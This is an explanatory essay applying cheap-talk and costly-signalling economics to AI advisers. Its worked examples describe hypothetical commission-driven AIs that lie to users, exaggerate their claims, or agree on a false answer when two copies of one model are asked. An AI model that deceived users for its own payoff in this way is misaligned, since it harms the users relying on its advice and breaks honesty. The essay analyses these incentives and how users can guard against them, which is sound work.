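Many advisers, such as a salesperson on commission or a lawyer seeking a ruling, want the same action whatever the truth is. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) worked out how much such an adviser can gain by talking. In their opening example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure that it is good.

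If the think tank told the truth and the lawmaker believed it, its payoff would be 1 or 2, depending on the state. This isn't an equilibrium, because the think tank would always claim that reform 2 was good. But honest reporting, if believed, guarantees it at least 1, and Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a sender can reach any payoff better than that of silence if some way of revealing information would guarantee it. The sender gains credibility by making the message with the higher payoff less reliable, which they call "degrading self-serving information". Here the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and also one time in three when it is bad. This lowers the lawmaker's confidence in that recommendation to exactly three-quarters, and he follows it half the time. Both recommendations then give the think tank a payoff of 1.

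The think tank would do better if it could commit to this reporting rule, because the lawmaker could then follow every recommendation. The think tank would average about 1.67. Without that commitment, the lawmaker cannot always follow the recommendations, or the think tank would gain by lying. The recommendation game at g = 2 has the same structure, and the AI averages 1.25 without commitment and 2.33 with it.

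Lipnowski and Ravid also study a broker who earns a fee on every trade. In the equilibrium that is best for both sides, the broker tells the investor only whether to hold more or less than a certain amount. That amount does not depend on the fee, so a higher fee makes the investor pay more for the same information.

These results require the receiver to know the sender's payoffs precisely. Suppose an AI earns about 2 for X and 1 for Y, whichever is better, and the user follows "X" half the time and "Y" always. An AI that earns 2.1 for X will always say "X", and one that earns 1.9 will always say "Y", so neither AI's message depends on the state. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that persuasion is generically impossible when the sender's preferences are not public and do not depend on the state. Persuasion can still work if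 those preferences depend on the state a little. The AI in the recommendation game also gets 1 for a good match, so it strictly prefers to say "X" when X is better, and the user can still believe it despite a small doubt about g.

### Credible advice that serves the adviser

To be credible, the adviser in all these examples has to say less than it knows or accept being believed only part of the time. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, describe situations in which it has to do neither. The adviser recommends the action it likes best, and the receiver follows the recommendation despite knowing this.

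One of their examples can be put in terms of a doctor recommending one of several numbered treatments to a patient. The patient wants an outcome of 0, and his loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. The doctor wants an outcome of b. When the doctor recommends treatment 7, the patient can infer that it produces exactly b. He can also infer that either treatment 8 or treatment 9 produces 0, but he can't tell which. Every other treatment, including the wrong one of these two, produces 100b. If he follows the advice, he loses b². If he guesses between 8 and 9, he has an even chance of losing 10,000b². Guessing would make sense only if he were more than 99.99 per cent sure which of the two was right.

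The patient cannot undo this kind of advice by subtracting b, as the firm could in the storage example, because he learns a lot about treatment 7 from the recommendation but too little about the neighbouring treatments.

Aybas and Callander's main model has a continuous range of actions. The outcome starts at a known status quo above the expert's bias, b, and varies randomly as the action increases, with an average fall of |μ| and an added variance of σ² per unit of action. The expert recommends the first action that brings the outcome to b. If the receiver goes a small distance x further, the average fall reduces his expected squared loss by about 2b|μ|x, but the added variance increases it by σ²x. He therefore follows the recommendation exactly when b ≤ σ²/(2|μ|), so a more biased expert can be believed when the environment is less predictable. If the range of actions is short enough, the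 expert can be believed with an even larger bias, up to the distance between the status quo and the receiver's ideal, because the recommended action may then be the best available for both of them.

This outcome is efficient because no other action would make one side better off without making the other worse off. It also passes Farrell's neologism test, which no equilibrium of the storage example at b = 0.04 passes. The receiver does better than he would without advice. But the expert gets exactly the action it would have chosen with full authority over the decision, and within the range where the equilibrium exists, a larger bias makes the expert better off and the receiver worse off. A user who finds that she can rationally follow an AI's advice every time may therefore have learned only that she could not improve on it herself, which does not show that the advice is in her interest.

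The result depends on exactly what the receiver doesn't know. In another of Aybas and Callander's examples, he knows how far his ideal action is from the recommended one but not in which direction. He follows the advice only if he believes both directions are equally likely. If he believes one is even slightly more likely, he adjusts the recommended action.

### Asking a second adviser

A user who cannot check one AI's advice might ask another AI. Economists including Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002) have studied whether competition between experts can make them credible. The recommendation game shows when competition might have this effect.

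Suppose the user asks two AIs separately, one with a commission of 2 on X and the other with a commission of 2 on Y. She follows them when they agree and walks away when they disagree. If Y is better and both say so, the first AI gets 1. If it says "X" instead, she walks away and it gets 0. The second AI is in the same position when X is better. Honesty is now an equilibrium, and the user gets 1 instead of 0.67. Her threat to walk away is also reasonable, because when each AI recommends the option that pays it more, she can't tell which one is lying.

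If both AIs have their commission on X, honesty can still be an equilibrium, but a much less stable one. When Y is better, an AI that lies alone gains nothing, but if both say "X" and she believes them, each gets 2 instead of 1. They can do this if they can coordinate, or if the second hears the first one's answer before giving its own. With opposed commissions they can't make such a deal, because in each state one of them would get nothing from the lie.

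Two copies of one model with the same instructions don't need to coordinate. Whatever leads one to say "X" leads the other to say it too, so neither risks being exposed by the other's honesty. Their choice is therefore between two honest answers, worth 1 to each copy, and two lies, worth 2. The user is no better informed than she was with one adviser, and the agreement may give her false confidence. Asking again helps only if the lies come from chance variation between answers, in which case a single "Y" among many answers would reveal the problem. If the copies work under different operators, the second could expose a commission that the first one's operator had set, but presumably not a leaning that both acquired in training.

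Battaglini's idea, which Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe as a "dimension of agreement", applies when a decision has several parts. Suppose a firm must choose an amount of storage and a level of security. One AI is biased toward too much storage but shares the firm's interests on security, and the other is biased on security but shares the firm's interests on storage. The firm can ask each AI only about the part on which it shares the firm's interests. Neither AI's answer then affects the part on which that AI is biased, so both can be honest however large their biases are. This doesn't work for storage if both AIs are biased toward too much of it, and copies of one model have this problem because they share the same biases.

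According to *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), Ambrus and Lu showed in 2014 that several advisers can come arbitrarily close to revealing everything even if each observes the state with some error, provided the range of states is large enough. But the 2021 paper's own result shows that adding a second adviser may mainly benefit the advisers. In its model, being checked against each other gives them the payoff they would get from commitment. In the recommendation game, that would leave the user no better off than she was with one adviser who lies some of the time.

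### When the second opinion is predictable

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institutional adviser whose users may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser doesn't know whether a given user will consult one, but it can predict the assistant's advice, often by asking the same tool. The user takes a weighted average of her own estimate and the advice she receives.

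Suppose a firm needs 50 terabytes, its own estimate and the assistant's are both 50, and the adviser wants it to buy 60. The firm averages the numbers it has, giving the adviser's recommendation the same weight as its own estimate and the assistant's estimate twice that weight. If the firm never consults the assistant, the adviser recommends 70 and the firm buys 60. If the firm always consults the assistant, the adviser recommends 90 and the firm still buys 60.

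Only uncertainty about whether the firm will consult the assistant keeps the adviser from hitting its target. If the firm consults the assistant half the time, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives a recommendation of 74, and the firm buys 62 without the assistant and 56 with it. With these weights, the squared gap between the adviser's target and what the firm buys is largest when the firm consults the assistant two times in three.

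The firm in this model is much less suspicious than the receivers in the rest of the theory. It gives the recommendation a fixed weight without considering why the adviser would say "90". If it considered this, it would discount the number, as the audience discounts the news network. So the model is best read as a warning about users who average the advice they get without thinking about where it comes from.

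Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. The advice consisted of fixed numbers labelled as coming from an enterprise AI or a personal AI. When participants saw both, they gave a weight of about 0.37 to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first estimate. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri tried to help participants reach the right answer by making the enterprise AI's error equal and opposite to the personal AI's, so that a simple average of the two would be correct. Participants' average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the adjustment worked. Part of the reason may be that participants also gave weight to their own estimates.

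The model also covers the case where the adviser can predict only part of an assistant's answer. The adviser then offsets that part, but the rest still reaches the user. A second opinion protects the user most when it draws on something the first adviser cannot reproduce.

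## Credibility that is paid for with costly signals

The advisers discussed so far could offer only words. An older line of thought in economics starts from the suspicion that words alone prove nothing, and holds that a claim deserves belief when the speaker backs it with an action that someone making a false claim would not take. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in 1973, in a model of job applicants who go to school to impress employers.

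### Spence's example

Suppose half of all workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Workers know their own ability, but the employer does not, so it pays each worker what it expects her to produce. Before applying, a worker can get an amount y of schooling, which costs a low-ability worker y and a high-ability worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. In this example, schooling doesn't affect how much anyone produces.

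The employer pays 2 to workers who have at least y\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Workers then choose either 0 or y\*, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A low-ability worker nets 1 without schooling and 2 − y\* with it, so she skips it if y\* is above 1. A high-ability worker nets 2 − y\*/2 with schooling, so she gets it if y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types, and the employer is right about who produces what.

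| | No schooling | Schooling, if y\* = 1.2 | Schooling, if y\* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ability worker | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High-ability worker | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Economists call the condition behind this result *single crossing*. In words, a little more of the signal must cost the better type less than it costs the worse type. In symbols, let ω be ability and c(y, ω) the cost of schooling. Then for every y′ > y and ω′ > ω,

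c(y′, ω′) − c(y, ω′) < c(y′, ω) − c(y, ω).

Here c(y, ω) = y/ω, which satisfies the single-crossing condition. The name comes from a graph of schooling against wages. A curve joining all the combinations that a low-ability worker likes equally well crosses the corresponding curve for a high-ability worker at most once. If schooling cost everyone y, both types would weigh the same cost against the same rise in wages and make the same choice.

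The signal is informative but wasteful. If nobody could go to school, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. At y\* = 1.2, low-ability workers get 1 and high-ability workers get 1.4 after the cost of schooling, so both are worse off than they would be without the signal. A high-ability worker still can't gain by refusing to go, because the employer would take her for a low-ability one. (If three-quarters of workers had low ability, the average would be 1.25 and the able ones would gain from the signal.)

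There is a good argument against a schooling requirement of 1.8, which wastes more than one of 1.2. A low-ability worker would not get 1.2 of schooling even if it convinced the employer that she had high ability, because she would end up with 0.8 instead of 1. An employer that requires 1.8 should therefore believe that an applicant with 1.2 has high ability. The same reasoning applies to any requirement above 1, so the requirement should fall to about 1, the least that keeps low-ability workers out.

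### The same price for everyone

A signal that costs every sender the same can still separate senders who gain different amounts from being believed. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game destroy some of its own money in front of the receiver. Burning a given amount costs the sender the same in every state.

Burning money would help in the recommendation game at g = 2. Persuading the user to take X instead of Y is worth 3 to the AI if X is better, but only 1 if Y is better. Suppose the user believes "X" only when the AI burns an amount z between 1 and 3, and takes Y otherwise. The AI then burns the money only if X is better, so the user always gets the better option. Her payoff is 1, compared with 0.67 when the AI could only talk. With z just above 1, the AI averages about 1.5, compared with 1.25, so both gain even though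 the AI burns money half the time.

An AI that cared only about its fees could not make its advice credible by burning money. If it earned 2 for X and 1 for Y, whichever was better for the user, persuading the user to take X would be worth 1 to it in both states, so it would pay as much to back a false "X" as a true one. Burned money works as a signal only if the adviser has some stake in the quality of the user's decision.

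In the storage example, burned money can convey the exact state. Suppose the AI burns 2bω, measured in the same units as its loss, and the firm infers ω from the amount. If the AI burns the amount for a state that is higher than the truth by d, the firm buys ω + d, and the AI's total loss is

(d − b)² + 2b(ω + d) = d² + b² + 2bω.

This is smallest at d = 0, so the AI never gains by exaggerating, however large its bias. When the firm needs more storage, the AI gains more from an extra terabyte, so it is willing to burn more.

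Such precision is expensive. At b = 0.04 the AI burns 0.04 on average, which brings its expected loss to 0.0416. With four vague messages it lost 0.0148. The firm's expected loss falls from 0.0132 to zero, so the extra cost to the AI is about twice the benefit to the firm. If the AI could choose before learning ω, it would rather stay vague. (In an experiment based on this example, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, found that senders mostly preferred free messages too.)

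The AI can also combine messages with burned money. At b = 0.04, it can keep its three lower messages and burn money only when the firm needs more than 51 terabytes. The amount burned rises from about 0.04 in state 0.51 to 0.08 in state 1, so the firm learns the exact need in that range. Austen-Smith and Banks had claimed that such a precise section could always be added at the top of the scale without giving up any of the messages. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found a mistake in the proof. The claim holds under condition (M), which the storage example satisfies. Without that condition, Kartik could show only that the precise section can replace the top message, though full precision remains possible.

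Two more of Kartik's results limit how much burning money can add to cheap talk. Apart from exceptional cases, free messages can be informative alongside the option to burn money only if they could also be informative without it. If the AI's bias is above 1/4, for example, the firm can learn from how much the AI burns, but the accompanying words add nothing. And if the AI has very little money to burn, burning it adds almost no credibility, because every equilibrium is close to one that cheap talk could have produced.

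### Handicaps and the cost of cheating

Biologists arrived at a similar idea through the peacock's train, which looks dangerous to its owner. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays give females reliable information about a male because they reduce his chance of survival. He later extended this into the Handicap Principle, which holds that any signal must be costly to be reliable. According to Penn and Számadó's *The Handicap Principle* (2019), the idea remained controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that seemed to vindicate it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes Grafen's conclusion that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

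In Grafen's model, each increase in display costs a weak male more than it costs a strong one. This is Spence's condition, which restricts how the cost rises for each type but doesn't require the strong male's cost to be high. Penn and Számadó therefore argue that the model contradicts Zahavi, who held that waste itself makes a signal reliable. Males in the model invest in display as efficiently as they can.

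*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs honest equilibria in which the signal costs nothing, even though the two sides' interests conflict. It does this for Grafen's game and for one in which chicks beg their parents for food. A change to Spence's example shows how this can happen. Suppose the required course costs a high-ability worker nothing and would cost a low-ability worker 1.5. High-ability workers take it, low-ability workers do not, and nobody pays anything. The course would separate them just as well if high-ability workers enjoyed it. Honesty depends on what it would cost a low-ability worker to pass as a high-ability one, and the costs people actually pay don't reveal that amount. Lachmann and colleagues therefore advise against testing the theory by measuring what signals cost in equilibrium.

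Számadó, Zachar and colleagues proved a general version in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023). They split the cost of signalling into the cost of sending the honest signal and the change in cost when the sender chooses a different one. For signalling to be honest, only the second part has to meet a condition. The first can be positive, zero or negative, where a negative cost means that the sender benefits from the signal whatever the receiver does.

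The cost in the storage example can be split in the same way. An AI that burns the amount for state ω′ when the truth is ω pays 2bω′, which equals 2bω plus 2b(ω′ − ω). Only the second term discourages exaggeration. A fine of 2b per unit of exaggeration would keep the AI honest at no cost to it, but someone would have to know ω to impose the fine. Burning money works even if nobody else ever learns ω, but an honest AI has to pay too, because a claim costs the same whether or not it is true.

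This helps to explain why some models seemed to show that honesty is always costly. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a well-known model by John Maynard Smith, a child uses a single signal to communicate need, and *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* notes that complete honesty there requires a relatively high cost. Models of begging chicks likewise predicted one particular cost for honest begging. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, showed that this prediction holds only if the cost of the signal does not depend on the chick's condition. The correction leaves Spence's logic intact, but it means a receiver needs to know what the same signal would have cost a sender who was lying, and the actual sender's cost can be a poor guide to that.

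### When writing became cheap

Job applications can show what happens when a signal loses its cost. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button, and employers cannot see who has used it.

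Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the proposals on nine criteria. The five that concerned how closely a proposal engaged with the particular job counted double. A worker who had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and sending the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. That was evidently enough effort to serve as a signal, because workers who spent longer sent better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

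| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of proposals (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in a hired worker's chance of a five-star completion, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

Proposals from the site's own tool averaged 11.88, and those that workers had spent longer on tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a well-tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Effort still predicted good work. The comparison of ratings is less reliable than the figures on demand because it covers only workers who were hired, and only 1,659 of them in the later period.

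To estimate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-style model, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, and workers as a group lost 4 per cent of their gains from the market. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. The simulation assumes a complete loss of signalling, but the $14.85 in the table suggests that the actual loss was only partial.

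Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of the writing tool on the same site more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs over eight months in 2023. They measured how closely a proposal was tailored to the job post by the overlap in their distinctive words. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they compared these workers with the rest. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. GPT-4 had come out a month before the launch and may account for some of the fall.

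The correlation also fell for proposals that workers had written without the tool. Employers could not tell these from proposals written with it, so careful writers lost credibility too. Employers with recent hiring experience reacted more strongly. Employers overall began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. This may not have helped them much, because reputation and the other visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability in Galdin and Silbert's model. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the launch, which is compatible with the simulation if the signal had only weakened or if the market needed longer to adjust.

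Both papers rely on one website, and the senders in both are people. They support the general mechanism, in which a signal loses its value once worse types can send it as easily as better ones. They are weaker evidence of how people respond to an AI that speaks on its own behalf.

### Signals an AI adviser can send

Most of the usual signs of care in writing take an AI adviser little effort. A model with a leaning towards X can produce a long answer, a polished layout, a list of citations or a claim to be 95 per cent sure as easily as a model without one. Burned money can make a message credible even when both models give up the same amount, but that amount has to be large. At g = 2 the AI would have to give up more than 1, which is its whole reward for a good match, and it gives up far less than that by writing a few hundred extra words.

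Some outputs do separate capable models from weak ones. A weak model may be unable to solve a hard problem however much effort it spends, so a correct solution is a good signal of ability if the user can recognise it. It is a poor signal of aims, because an AI with g = 2 may be just as capable as one with g = 0.5. Citations can help a user who opens them, but then she is checking the evidence herself. If she doesn't open them, she can't tell an invented reference from a real one.

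Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that an AI's costly signals "can be diluted by cheap talk such as the semblance of competence". Output can look competent without being accurate, so the user has to verify it, and how hard that is depends on her knowledge of the subject and of AI. Hila expects users who care most about getting a lot done to treat fluency and confidence as signs of reliability, and so to discover errors late. The argument is conceptual, and the paper presents no data. It also counts high-quality output as a costly signal, but by Spence's test that is true only if bad advisers find such output harder to produce than good ones do. Hila's main point still holds, because if good and bad advisers can produce equally fluent text, the fluency gives the user no reason to trust either.

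Advice against the adviser's own interest is more promising, for the same reason that "Y" was believable in the recommendation game. A shopping assistant that tells a customer to keep her old phone gives up a sale. But the user can recognise such a sacrifice only if she knows what the adviser stands to gain. If she wrongly believes the AI earns its commission on Y, she will mistake an honest "Y" for a sales pitch and a dishonest "X" for a sacrifice. A biased adviser may also accept a small loss now to be believed later, when more is at stake.

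### Warranties and bonds

Suppose the operator's warranty pays the user w for each wrong recommendation. At g = 2, a false "X" brings 2 − w and an honest "Y" brings 1, so honesty is an equilibrium if w is at least 1. This assumes that the operator's losses affect how the AI behaves, for instance because the operator trains it to avoid them. An honest AI never triggers the payment, so it averages 2, compared with 1.5 when it had to burn money. The warranty is the kind of signal Lachmann and colleagues described, one that is costly only for liars.

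It can be free only because someone finds out afterwards which option was better. The user no longer has to check the advice before she acts, but she, a court or an insurer has to check it later. If they detect only one in ten false recommendations, w has to be at least 10.

Mistaken claims raise the cost further. Suppose users prove their case after half of all false recommendations, but also win compensation after one in ten correct ones, perhaps because a good choice turned out badly. A lie now raises the expected payment by 0.4w, so w has to be at least 2.5. An honest AI's operator then pays 0.25 per recommendation on average, and some of the waste in Spence's example returns. In general, if p is the chance of paying after a false recommendation and f the chance of paying after a true one, honesty requires

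w ≥ 1/(p − f).

As p and f get closer together, the necessary payment grows without limit.

Users can also learn about a model's reliability from a warranty before anyone makes a claim. If every error is detected, a promise to pay 10 for each wrong recommendation costs an average of 0.2 per recommendation when the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 3 when it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. An operator that earns 2 per recommendation can afford the promise only with the better model. This is Spence's example with the operator in place of the worker, and it requires the operator to know how often its model is wrong.

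Users may doubt that the operator will be able or willing to pay when payment is due. A bond addresses that doubt because the operator deposits the money with a third party in advance and forfeits it if the advice proves wrong. The third party still has to decide whether the advice was wrong. For a choice between two insurance policies, that may mean waiting years for a claim and then working out what the other policy would have paid. If the user never makes a claim, she may never learn from experience which policy would have served her better.

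## Credibility from an adviser that bears a cost for lying

A warranty or a bond requires someone to judge the advice later, but an adviser that is averse to stating falsehoods does not. Economists model this aversion as a *lying cost*, a loss that the sender bears when the literal content of its message departs from the truth. In people, it may come from conscience, the effort of keeping a false report consistent, or fear of an audit. In an AI, it would be a disposition, presumably acquired in training, to give up some of what it otherwise pursues rather than state something false. The theory predicts the effects of a lying cost of a given size, but experiments have to measure how large the cost is in people or in models.

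Suppose that in the recommendation game with g = 2, the AI bears a fixed cost k whenever it recommends the worse option. When Y is better, a false "X" brings the AI 2 − k if the user complies, and an honest "Y" brings it 1. Truthful advice is therefore an equilibrium if k is at least 1, or at least g − 1 for any commission g above 1. In this equilibrium, the user gets 1, the AI averages 2, and the AI never incurs the cost. A warranty with perfect detection gave the same figures.

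A lying cost below 1 doesn't help the user. At k = 0.5, the AI still says "X" two-thirds of the time when Y is better, but she follows that advice three-quarters of the time instead of half. The AI's average payoff rises from 1.25 to about 1.63, and hers stays at 0.67.

Even a very small lying cost rules out babbling, provided that the AI has to name one of the two options. If the user ignored the AI's advice, it would gain nothing by lying and would avoid the cost k by telling the truth. It would therefore tell the truth, and she would do better to listen. Chung and Harbaugh included lying costs in their model partly for this reason. These costs also remove equilibria in which "X" means that Y is better.

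### A cost that grows with the lie

In the storage example the AI can tell lies of any size, and it seems natural that a big lie should cost more than a small one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. Every message has a literal meaning, "you need m", where m is a number between 0 and 1. The firm's loss is still (a − ω)². The AI's loss becomes

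(a − ω − b)² + k(m − ω)².

The second term depends only on what the AI says and what is true, not on what the firm believes, so it is not a deception cost. When k = 0, this is the game Crawford and Sobel studied. Suppose k = 1 and b = 0.12, so the AI would like the firm to buy 12 terabytes too many.

Suppose for the moment that the AI makes a different claim in every state, and write ρ(ω) for its claim in state ω. The firm can then work out ω from the number it hears. An AI in state ω could instead make the claim that belongs to a slightly higher state, ω + d. The firm would buy ω + d, which is nearer to the AI's ideal of ω + b, and the first part of the AI's loss would fall by about 2bd. But its claim would also be higher, by about ρ′(ω)d, where ρ′(ω) is the rate at which claims rise with the state. That would add about 2k(ρ(ω) − ω)ρ′(ω)d to the lying cost. The AI stays with its own claim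 only if the two amounts are equal, which gives

ρ′(ω) = b / (k(ρ(ω) − ω)).

For claims to rise with the state, ρ(ω) has to be greater than ω, so the AI must exaggerate. The cost of a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from moving the firm's purchase grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough lie gains the AI more than it costs. An AI that was expected to tell the truth would therefore always exaggerate. It stops exaggerating further only when the added cost equals the added gain. If claims rise one for one with the state, ρ′ is 1 and the exaggeration is b/k, which is 0.12 here.

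At the bottom of the scale the exaggeration is zero. The firm cannot think less of a need of 0 than that it is 0, so an AI in that state gains nothing by paying to distinguish itself from lower ones. Starting from ρ(0) = 0, the condition has an exact solution. It is easiest to write from the firm's side, as the need that lies behind a claim of m:

ω = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

If the adviser claims 10 terabytes, the firm needs about 3, and if it claims 20, the firm needs about 10. The correction has almost reached its limit by 50 terabytes, so the firm subtracts 12 from claims of 50 or more.

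### Why exaggerate to someone who is not fooled

When the state is 0.50, the AI reports "0.62" and the firm buys 0.50. Economists call this *inflated language*, meaning that claims exceed the truth and an informed receiver expects and discounts the excess. The AI bears a lying cost, but the firm buys the same amount as it would if it knew the truth. It seems that the AI could avoid this cost by reporting 0.50.

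It cannot do so alone. Here is what happens if an AI in state 0.50 says something else while the firm discounts as before.

| The AI says | The firm buys | AI's loss from the purchase | Lying cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the truth) | 0.38 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.042 |

If the AI told the plain truth, a firm that expects exaggeration would underestimate its need. On hearing "0.50", the firm concludes that it needs only 0.38. A bigger exaggeration would bring the purchase close to the AI's ideal, but the added cost of lying would outweigh the gain. If the AI could tell the truth and be believed, it would lose only 0.014. Kartik compares its position with that of Spence's workers, who go to school because the employer would otherwise think them less able than they are.

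In Crawford and Sobel's model, any words can carry any meaning, so no claim can be called inflated. When the literal meaning matters to the sender, inflation can be measured and explained. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to issue inflated recommendations when their bank does business with the company they cover. The more an analyst's pay and reputation depend on accuracy, the higher his k and the smaller the inflation should be.

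### Where the claims run out

By the formula above, an AI in state 0.88 would already have to claim 1, leaving no higher claim for the states above 0.88. Kartik proves that, for this reason, no equilibrium reveals every state, however large k is. He studies equilibria in which the AI makes a different claim in each state below some cutoff t and the highest claim in every state above t.

The cutoff is lower than 0.88, because an AI somewhat below that point would rather join the states above it. To find it, compare what an AI exactly at t loses in each case. If it makes its own claim, the firm buys t, which is 0.12 below the AI's ideal, and the exaggeration is also 0.12 (or a hair less). The total loss is 0.0144 + 0.0144 = 0.0288. If it claims 1, the firm knows only that the need is somewhere between t and 1, and buys the midpoint. Write x for 1 − t. The purchase is then x/2 above the true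 need, the lie is of size x, and the AI is indifferent when

(x/2 − 0.12)² + x² = 0.0288.

The solution is x = 0.166, so the cutoff is 0.834. An AI just below the cutoff claims about 0.95, and one just above it claims 1. The firm should never hear a number between those two claims. If it does, it buys 0.834, and no AI gains by making such a claim.

So the firm learns the exact figure for any need up to 83 terabytes. For larger needs it hears "100 terabytes" and buys 92. Its expected loss is x³/12, or about 0.0004. At the same bias with k = 0, the best the two sides can do is use two vague messages, one for needs below 26 terabytes and one for needs above, and the firm's expected loss is 0.035. If it let the AI decide, its expected loss would be 0.0144.

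The AI gains as well. Its total expected loss falls from 0.050 to 0.027, because its lying costs, which average 0.012, are smaller than the loss it avoids by no longer being vague. To reveal every state at this bias by burning money, the AI would have to burn 0.12 on average, ten times as much, because a lying cost falls only on the exaggeration.

Other equilibria may exist. Kartik defends his choice with a refinement by the economists Bernheim and Severinov, which restricts what a receiver may infer from an unexpected claim and leaves only equilibria of this form. When b = 0.12 and k = 1, there is exactly one such equilibrium.

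### How much the size of the cost matters

| k (with b = 0.12) | What the firm learns | Exaggeration just below the cutoff | Firm's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | whether ω is above 0.26 | – | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.014 | whether ω is above 0.26 | – | 0.0352 | 0.0543 |
| 0.25 | ω exactly, up to 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.0070 | 0.0443 |
| 1 | ω exactly, up to 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.0269 |
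| 10 | ω exactly, up to 0.98 | 0.012 | below 0.000001 | 0.0158 |

As k grows without limit, the cutoff approaches 1 and the claims approach the truth. The firm's purchases always lie between 0 and 1, so the gain from lying is limited, and a high enough cost of lying outweighs it.

In the second row, where k = 0.014, the cost of lying is so low that the AI claims "100 terabytes" whatever the firm needs. But Kartik assumes that the language is rich enough to make this claim in several ways, and the AI can choose among them at no extra cost. It might say "100 terabytes" when the need is below 0.26 and "100 terabytes, without question" when it is above. The firm ignores the number and attends to the wording, so it learns exactly as much as it did at k = 0. The AI is worse off than at k = 0 because it now bears a cost for lying, even though the lie doesn't fool the firm.

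This arrangement lasts only while k is small. The AI in state 0 has the strongest incentive to abandon it. If it claims 1 in the wording for low needs, the firm buys 0.13, which is only 0.01 from the AI's ideal, so the AI loses 0.0001 plus the lying cost k. If it says "0", the firm buys nothing and the AI loses 0.0144. It therefore makes the inflated claim for any k up to about 0.0143. Babbling fails with even the smallest lying cost, because the AI in state 0 would rather reveal its state, as in the test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed.

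An earlier version of the theory, Kartik's (2004) *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, treats the number and the wording as two separate channels. A sales agent has to submit a formal forecast, which takes work to falsify, and can add a remark when he hands it in. If he says "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual", his manager may learn more from that than from the forecast. So an observer who sees every agent submit the same inflated number can't conclude that the manager learns nothing, because the agents' remarks may be informative.

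Lying costs matter most where cheap talk conveys no information, as in the storage example with a bias of 25 terabytes, where babbling was the only equilibrium. If the AI has a lying cost of k = 1, the firm learns every need up to 66 terabytes exactly, and its expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.003. Some information gets through whenever the bias b is less than k + 1/4. With k = 1, the AI's claims convey no information only if it wants the firm to overbuy by at least 125 terabytes, on a scale of 100.

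### When there is always a higher claim

In these examples high states pool because nobody can credibly claim to need more than 100 terabytes. A share price forecast, by contrast, may have no obvious highest figure. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied states with no upper limit. Their model has an equilibrium that reveals every state at any positive k, however small. The claims follow the same condition as before, but a higher one is always available. As the state rises, the exaggeration approaches b/k.

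For a moderate lying cost, the difference between the two results is mostly one of scale, even though full revelation is always possible in one and never possible in the other. At b = 0.12 and k = 1, the group of states that share the top claim spans about 17 terabytes. It would still span about 17 terabytes if the scale ran to 1,000 terabytes, because the indifference condition at the cutoff would hardly change, but that would be under 2 per cent of the scale. Kartik and colleagues make the general point that this group shrinks relative to the range of states as the range grows.

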